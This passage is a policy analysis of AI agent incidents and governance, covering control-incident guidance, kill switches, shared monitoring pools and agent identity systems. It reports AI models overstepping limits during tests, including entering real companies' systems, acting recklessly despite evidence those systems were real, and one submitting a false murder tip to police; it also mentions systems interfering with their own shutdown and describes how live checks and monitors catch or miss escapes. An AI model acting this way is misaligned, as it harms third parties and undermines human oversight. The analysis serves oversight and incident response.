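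Similar incidents affected other government bodies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. AFP reports that the White House was among the organisations affected by unintended actions. Anthropic said these newer cases had minimal real-world impact.

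Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Parnes puts Google's delay at about four months, and says OpenAI took 84 days to inform Australia about one of its cases. The companies may count from different events, so these figures don't show which was slowest.

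### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic initially said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, which had appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after closer analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

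Anthropic had published early to inform others quickly, which was probably the right choice. Affected organisations can act once they know the time, account and systems involved, even if they don't know why the model acted as it did. A first notice could give those facts, describe the cause as provisional and promise to send corrections. The company whose database lost records, for example, needs to know about the deletion more urgently than it needs a theory of the model's behaviour.

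Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new check that runs during tests. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In later trials, Anthropic found that its live checks reliably caught behaviour like that in the earlier incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI case. The company also set new requirements for outside testers. In October, it switched off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

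METR's investigation should provide a check on this account. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

### Ten practices for "control incidents"

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train and test agents. The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on their task, or the controls that ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

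A control incident originates with an AI system, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. It doesn't have to involve hacking. The National Law Review lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among the agencies' examples.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes prompt injection. The leaked invoice was not a control incident, because someone had written the instruction into the skill. If the agent had sent the invoice to a stranger for help with an unreadable line, without being told to, that might have been a control incident. The false murder tip is harder to classify. Nobody told Claude to pose as a witness, and a ban on deceiving the police was surely implicit, but a tip that nobody read may not be "significant". It could still count as a near-miss.

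According to the BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises, this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, when nobody knows why the agent acted. That is a problem if a company has to choose a procedure before it can respond, but the finance team would start by revoking the agent's tokens and saving its records in either case. The cause matters for the repair, because a harmful skill has to be removed from every company's machines, while a fault in the model means its developer has to change the model.

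The practices follow five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Limit the agent's access; hold drills; give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Define what each agent may do; monitor it; test the monitors |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Save evidence; stop the affected run; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to test the new controls |
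| Report | 8 to 10 | Tell those affected; meet legal duties; share lessons with government and the public |

Recovery needs extra care if the model is still in training. NIST, NSA and CISA warn against procedures that would reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. They also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a training run starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

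After making any reports the law requires, companies can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies ask for the unsanctioned actions, the reasons for them and any damage to systems. Eurasia Review argues that such reports should be comparable across companies and countries. Each would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. A tester in one country could then check whether a fault found in another also affects its own work.

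Companies have reason to withhold details of incidents, because a frank report can help someone who sues them. The National Law Review advises having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that companies preserve their right to keep some material out of court. Near-misses are the easiest to leave out, because no one outside the company may ever learn of them. A database of voluntary reports would therefore undercount near-misses, and a company that reports many could be more honest than one that reports none, and not necessarily less safe.

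### Who helps the people affected?

Parnes criticises the agencies for writing guidance that doesn't address the third parties whose systems an agent enters. Parnes's employer could sell its services to those parties, but CISA's description of the intended audience doesn't mention them, which supports the criticism.

Under Practice 8, which partly addresses this problem, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. The security company in the PyPI case, which the model hadn't known existed, should receive such a notice under this guidance. But companies may ignore the guidance, and they can't notify anyone until they discover the incident.

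Guidance for recipients could be short. They need to publish an address where an AI company can reach someone who will act, which might have helped Anthropic contact the organisation it struggled to reach. They also need to know what to request: the exact times, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the data it took or changed, and any credentials it saw. Philadelphia police, for example, could find the false tip in their records if they had its date.

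The US government has signalled that incident notification may become compulsory. In October, leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, said that notifying those affected and fixing the damage "is not optional". The legal basis for that is unclear, because a week later the head of the force, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. The office of US Representative Casar has asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must inform the company's leaders, the government and affected parties. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

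An incident-reporting rule would need to specify who receives the report. Workshop slides published by NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body. A company could meet a duty based on that definition without telling the owner of a damaged database about the incident.

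### Evidence, containment and contracts

NIST held that workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings as Internal Report 8621. Participants warned that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. If the finance team reruns Monday's task and no invoice leaks, the skill could still have caused the original leak. The team needs the original records, so participants wanted better ways to preserve evidence and common formats for documenting incidents.

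Containment has to cover every service the agent can use. Shutting down the finance agent's host stops new calls from that host, but a sub-agent on another machine might still hold a valid token, and payments or messages might still be queued on the integration firm's server. The team would have to revoke the grant, confirm that each service refuses the old tokens and cancel any queued work. According to MeriTalk, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A company could prepare one command that revokes all of an agent's access, and practise using it.

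Contracts can settle in advance who has to help. Besides audit rights and access to evidence, participants wanted clauses on incident notices and clear lines of communication between suppliers, as ExecutiveGov reports. In its contract with the integration firm, the finance team could ask for:

- notice within 24 hours of any incident that may affect its data or tokens, with a named contact on each side
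- logs of its calls for at least six months, and copies within one working day during an incident
- an immediate stop to all calls under its account when it asks for one
- the same duties for any subcontractor that handles its calls

The time limits are examples, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large model provider. It has a better chance with a small integration firm, and it can still choose suppliers partly by their standard terms. For a free skill, the company has to rely on its own saved copy and logs.

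NIST plans to update its main incident guide, possibly in two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. The two parts need to share their opening steps because a team may not know at first which one applies. In the case of the leaked invoice, the finance team couldn't have known on Wednesday morning whether it was dealing with an attack or a malfunction.

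None of this gives an outsider the power to investigate. Anthropic chose to bring in METR and agreed the terms of its access. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would examine major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI but have no power to regulate. If Congress gave it the power to demand companies' records, a public board could examine even those that would rather not invite outside investigators.

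## What would governance through shared infrastructure require?

Reporting rules and investigations mostly help after the harm is done. A shared system could have warned every company that had Saturday's version of the invoice skill, and perhaps held back the next invoice.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind such systems. It defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents deal with their surroundings. The term excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as its memory and servers. Chan and colleagues compare agent infrastructure to road safety measures such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas driver training changes the driver. They want infrastructure to attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy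 harm.

### Attributing actions

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company, as a number plate links a car to its driver. The link needn't be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when someone needs it, for example to bring a claim.

An agent ID identifies one instance of an agent, meaning the model plus its tools, memory and history for one user. The accounting service could use this ID to block the finance team's hijacked agent without blocking every agent built on the same model. The ID could also link the agent's activity across services, which an ordinary access token can't do because it works for only one.

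Certification means having someone vouch for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential data after a negotiation. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, so a certificate to that effect would give false assurance. Certificates also go out of date. One issued to the finance team's agent on Friday would have described a different skill from the one it used on Monday.

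The certifier may be unreliable too. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because careless sites had the most to gain from certification. They suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to publish how they work.

### Shaping interactions

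An agent channel separates agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, the accounting service could close that channel while people kept working in their browsers. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that there might be little time to encourage such channels, because agents that can handle ordinary web pages have less reason to use them. By September 2026, Meta's agent Muse was shopping on pages designed for people.

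An oversight layer, such as an approval prompt or a gateway, monitors an agent and lets someone step in. Companies have good reason to build these layers because they make agents more usable. But a company that earns money when agents buy things may hesitate to let users restrict purchases.

Communication protocols let agents negotiate, share work and warn each other about security flaws, but they can also carry spam and malicious prompts. Commitment devices make promises enforceable. With escrow, for example, a third party holds the payment for 50 boxes of paper until they arrive. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays when its conditions are met, could replace the third party, but it would need a reliable source to confirm delivery.

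### Detecting and undoing harm

Chan and colleagues propose letting agents as well as people report incidents. This would help with agents that run on someone's own computer, where no provider is monitoring them but the services and other agents they interact with may notice a problem. The obvious risk is a large number of convincing false reports. In one small example, Claude submitted a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police without anyone asking it to.

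Rollbacks void or reverse an agent's actions. A bank can reverse a payment and the accounting service can cancel a bill, but nobody can reverse the leak of an invoice. Merchants may resist rollbacks because they can't plan around orders that might disappear. Free reversals also create a moral hazard, because companies have less reason to check their agents when whoever runs the rollback system bears the cost. Insurance premiums, or a charge for each reversal, would return some of that cost to the user.

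A delay before a transaction takes effect can make reversal unnecessary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes clearance periods during which people can stop a transaction. In one of its examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A clearance period would give the buyer time to cancel.

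The three functions depend on different people:

| Function | What must exist | Who must adopt it | Who mostly pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions | IDs that others can't forge, trusted issuers, a way to cancel credentials | Deployers, and the services that need to recognise the IDs | Deployers, for credentials and audits | Services that accept only their own accounts; users who want anonymity |
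| Shaping interactions | Separate interfaces, common message formats, monitors that can block a call | Host developers and services | The same companies, which can pass on the cost | Services that block agents; agents that use ordinary web pages |
| Detecting and undoing harm | Reporting formats, saved earlier states, the power to reverse an action | Services, banks, deployers and public bodies | Whoever reverses the action, unless users pay a premium | Merchants who fear cancelled orders; companies that fear bad publicity |

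A company can benefit from an oversight layer or a rollback system even if nobody else has one, but an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. This difference helps explain what companies have built so far.

### What existed by late 2026

| System | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oversight layers | In wide use within companies |
| Communication protocols | MCP in wide use for tools; A2A available for agents |
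| Agent channels | Many software interfaces, but agents also use pages for people |
| Identity binding and agent IDs | Products within companies; early schemes for shops and payments |
| Commitment devices | Signed payment mandates, escrow and smart contracts |
| Incident reporting | Some legal duties for model developers; otherwise voluntary |
| Rollbacks | Card reversals and corrections within single services; no common system |
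| Certification of agents | Mostly proposals, apart from approval by payment networks |
| Monitoring pooled across companies | Proposal |
| Emergency limits across companies | Proposals and bills |

The most advanced products work inside one organisation. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Blycha and colleagues describe a platform from NVIDIA that can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its sandbox. The finance team could use either product to stop its own agent, but not the same skill in another company.

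Systems that cross company boundaries are much less developed. Reid and colleagues call identity registries and reputation systems for open environments largely immature. They mention Project NANDA at MIT, which is building a registry that would give agents reputation scores based on measures like accuracy and past incidents. Because the scores would draw on agents' reports about each other, a group of agents could inflate them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also treats risk management for multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains as ongoing research.

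### Will private companies build the rest?

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan argues that companies will build most agent infrastructure. Customers want agents that they can control and that work with other services, so developers profit from providing these features. Companies have weaker reasons to build systems that manage shared risks, because customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on the stability of the economy.

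Chan thinks only one gap clearly needs government action now. If a business wants its agent to show an official ID, the government has to let others verify that ID. Otherwise, he recommends that governments monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, treats all agents fairly (neutrality) and works with rival systems (interoperability). If it falls short on any of these, governments could convene companies, regulate or set up new institutions.

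Events in 2026 support much of this. Companies developed standards such as MCP, signed web requests and payment mandates without waiting for legislation, and rivals share several of them. The prediction about shared risks has also held up, since pooled monitoring across companies is still a proposal.

His case on security looks weaker. He expected developers to take security seriously, because firms such as Google and Microsoft have reputations to protect, and to improve it after incidents. ClawHub did tighten its checks within weeks of ClawHavoc. But thousands of little-known operators run MCP servers and have no such reputation to protect. Many of the servers the Fudan team tested still accepted weak sign-ins more than a year after MCP tightened its rules for hosts.

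Chan wrote that it wasn't yet clear whether companies would favour some agents over others. The disputes over Amazon's store and WhatsApp are some evidence that they do. Both disputes are about access to a platform, but a company that controls access could also favour its own agents through an ID or reputation system.

The record on interoperability is mixed. MCP works across competing products, but Reid and colleagues warn that identity systems are vulnerable to lock-in and that no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together. Governments therefore have enough evidence to do more than monitor neutrality and basic server security. That doesn't mean they should build the systems themselves, since, as Chan notes, they may lack the technical skill and users may fear surveillance or censorship.

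### One skill in 4,000 companies

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a 2026 monograph, adapts a formula that banks use for loans. The adapted formula multiplies the probability that an agent does something harmful by the severity of the harm and by its "blast radius", or how much the harm can reach. This works for one agent but does not account for what happens when many companies depend on the same component.

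Suppose 4,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year that their invoice skill is compromised. If they use different skills that fail independently, about 40 companies are affected in a typical year. If they all use the same skill, none are affected in 99 years out of 100, and all 4,000 are affected at once in the remaining year. The average is 40 a year in both cases, but few marketplaces or security firms could help 4,000 customers in a single week.

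Keeping agents apart slows an attack that spreads from one agent to the next, but it doesn't help companies that all installed the same skill. The monograph concludes that only prevention or cutting off the shared exposure lowers that basic risk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, so using several may help less than it appears to.

Suppose the bookkeeper's skill is installed at all 4,000 companies when someone adds the line about "archive" copies. Each company sees its agent send one attachment to a new address, which may look normal. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem that separate monitoring systems can each report normal behaviour and miss a pattern visible only across all the agents.

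A pool could combine a few facts from each company: the skill's name and fingerprint, the type of action, the time, and whether the recipient was new. It wouldn't need the invoice or the e-mail. The name matters because an attacker could give each company's copy a different fingerprint.

To set a threshold, the pool needs to know how many innocent cases to expect. Suppose each company's agent has a 2% chance in any week of sending an attachment to a new address for an innocent reason. Across 4,000 companies, that gives 80 cases a week, or 16 per working day. If the cases are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √16 = 4. An alarm set at 36 cases a day is five standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would set it off on about one day in 85,000 for this skill, or about three times a year if the pool watched 1,000 equally popular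 skills.

When the count reached 36, most of those 36 companies would already have lost an invoice, but the other 3,964 could still be warned. The alarm would come later if fewer companies took part. With only 400 of them, setting the alarm at 10 would keep alarms triggered by chance at least as rare, but roughly 100 companies would be affected by the time it went off.

The cases aren't always independent. If the bookkeeper honestly added an archiving service that customers had asked for, hundreds of agents would contact a new address on the same morning. The count would look the same in a theft, so someone has to compare the two versions of the skill. Setting real thresholds would also require data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, shows that public catalogues reveal some of what agents could do, but it does not establish when their activity becomes a systemic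 risk, which it leaves to future research.

### From a warning to a stop

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes emergency limits in steps, from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after people had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. For the invoice skill, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Trigger | Who orders it | How it ends |
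|---|---|---|---|
| Warn every user of the skill | 36 cases in a day | The pool, automatically | The pool sends a correction if the alarm was false |
| Hold attachments that agents send while using the new version | The same alarm | Each host, if its customer agreed in advance | After four hours, unless a person extends it |
| Block the new version | A reviewer confirms the harmful line | The marketplace and host developers | A different reviewer decides the publisher's appeal within a day |
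| Stop all agents from sending attachments | The same attack appears in many unrelated skills | A public authority with a legal mandate | After one day, unless a court or board renews it |

A false alarm at the second step might delay a few messages, but pausing the whole skill for a day would cost more. If each of the 4,000 companies had to spend an hour entering invoices by hand, at 30 euros an hour, the pause would cost 120,000 euros. Suppose a real attack would cause 200 forged payments of 4,900 euros each, or 980,000 euros, and the pause would prevent them all. The pause would then be worthwhile if the chance that the alarm was real exceeded about 12%. Stopping agents in 400,000 companies at the same cost per company would cost 12 million euros, far more than the forged payments would total.

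The narrowest effective stop is therefore usually the best. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) adds that whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to verify that the stop worked. For the invoice skill, a marketplace could answer most of these questions in minutes if it kept old versions and knew which hosts had installed each one.

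The US government's action against two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what can happen without such preparation. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in practice shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The government relied on export control law, a use of it that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. It lifted the restriction after several weeks. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the order hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

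The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, would set clearer rules. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Such incidents would include a system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

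The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary decided. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives customers no similar right, although a shutdown could stop their work too. It also covers only costly AI systems from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it couldn't be used to order a marketplace to withdraw the bookkeeper's skill.

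The bill has not become law. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill. In California, a panel of experts recommended giving the state power to shut down agents in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes several layers of intervention, mandatory independent audits and a 48-hour deadline for reporting most safety incidents.

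### Where the stock-market comparison fails

Both ideas in the invoice example have precedents in finance. After the 1987 crash, US regulators standardised circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall sharply. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings regulators together to look for system-wide risks. Chan uses these examples to show that companies may underinvest in protection against shared failures until one happens.

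The comparison with stock markets works less well in the details. Trading on US exchanges stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Everyone can see the index, and the exchanges can stop the trades. Agents have no common price or central exchange. They act through thousands of services, and a sudden rise in activity may just be due to the end of the month.

Traders can use a 15-minute pause to calm down and check the news, but an agent that is following a harmful skill will carry on as before when the pause ends, unless someone has removed the skill. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that financial safeguards focus on human failure and weren't built for failures that arise when agents interact. It also warns that agents with similar models and training data may choose the same strategy without any agreement between their owners.

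Finally, a trading halt leaves people holding the same shares, but stopping agents may interrupt payrolls or security patches. Emergency plans therefore need exemptions and a way to do essential work by hand.

### Would a shared system make things worse?

A pool that can stop agents in thousands of companies is an attractive target. An attacker who could trigger false alarms might block invoices on the last day of the quarter. Automatic stops should therefore be narrow and expire quickly, and each company should be able to override them. Broader stops could require approval from two separate organisations. The pool also needs no access tokens for its members' accounts, so an intruder couldn't use it to enter them.

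Surveillance is harder to rule out. Even without e-mail text, a record of which agents contacted which addresses could reveal a company's suppliers. Replacing addresses with fingerprints offers little protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can calculate their fingerprints and find matches. The invoice pool avoids much of this risk by collecting only whether an address is new. It could also delete individual reports after adding them to the daily count, though investigators would then have less evidence.

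Some agents will stay outside any system. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a host cut off by one provider can switch to another company's model, including a foreign one. Hosts can also be tiny programs spread over several computers. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

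That is a strong argument against relying on model developers, but a service can refuse an agent whichever model it uses. The invoice agent can't post a bill without a valid token. Criminals can still steal tokens or attack badly protected systems, so shared infrastructure doesn't replace ordinary security. Reid and colleagues advise companies whose agents deal with unknown parties to assume that any of those parties may be hostile.

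Another objection is that a standard can spread before anyone has found its faults. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks. The protocol doesn't verify a network's claims about which other networks it can reach, so when a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home in 2008, it accidentally took the site offline worldwide. A version that verifies routes has been slow to spread, partly because each network gains little until others switch too.

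MCP's frequent revisions and deprecation policy reduce this risk, though old servers can keep running under old rules. Waiting also has drawbacks, as shown by agents shifting to ordinary web pages. Legislators could require results, such as being able to revoke an agent's access within minutes, and leave the choice of protocol open.

### Central registries and portable credentials

The objection about powerful incumbents depends largely on who holds agents' identities. Chaffer proposes "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled on the checks banks make on customers. They would cover who the agent is, who authorised it, what limits apply and whether its records show that it kept to them. Either a central registry or portable credentials could provide this information:

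| | Central registry | Portable credentials |
|---|---|---|
| How a service checks an agent | It looks the agent up | It checks a signature from an issuer it trusts |
| Main strength | One place to find the responsible company and cancel an entry | The agent can use the same credential at many services |
| Who can exclude an agent | The registry | Each issuer and each service |
| What happens in a failure | Every service may lose its checks | Agents from one issuer may be affected |
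| Privacy | The registry may see every look-up | The issuer needn't see each use |
| Hardest problem | Limiting the registry's power | Deciding which issuers to trust, and spreading cancellations quickly |

Blycha and colleagues favour an independent legal registry that would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They list the registry's governance and agents outside the framework among the limits and open questions. A mistaken removal from the registry could also cut a small company off from every customer.

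*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has each organisation issue credentials for its own agents, which avoids a single registry. The evidence is still limited. Most of its test cases ran inside one simulated organisation, and those that crossed organisational boundaries involved only two organisations. Four of the five AI judges were also models being tested.

Portable credentials can still leave a few issuers as gatekeepers. A public rule that lets any issuer qualify by passing published tests would help, as long as someone checks the issuers more carefully than TRUSTe checked websites.

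Agents and harmful components can be listed in separate systems. A list of permitted agents gives its operator power over who may do business, so there is a good case for having many issuers. A list of harmful skills works best if everyone can find it in one place and anyone can copy it if the original fails. The finance team could check that list every night without registering its agent with anyone.
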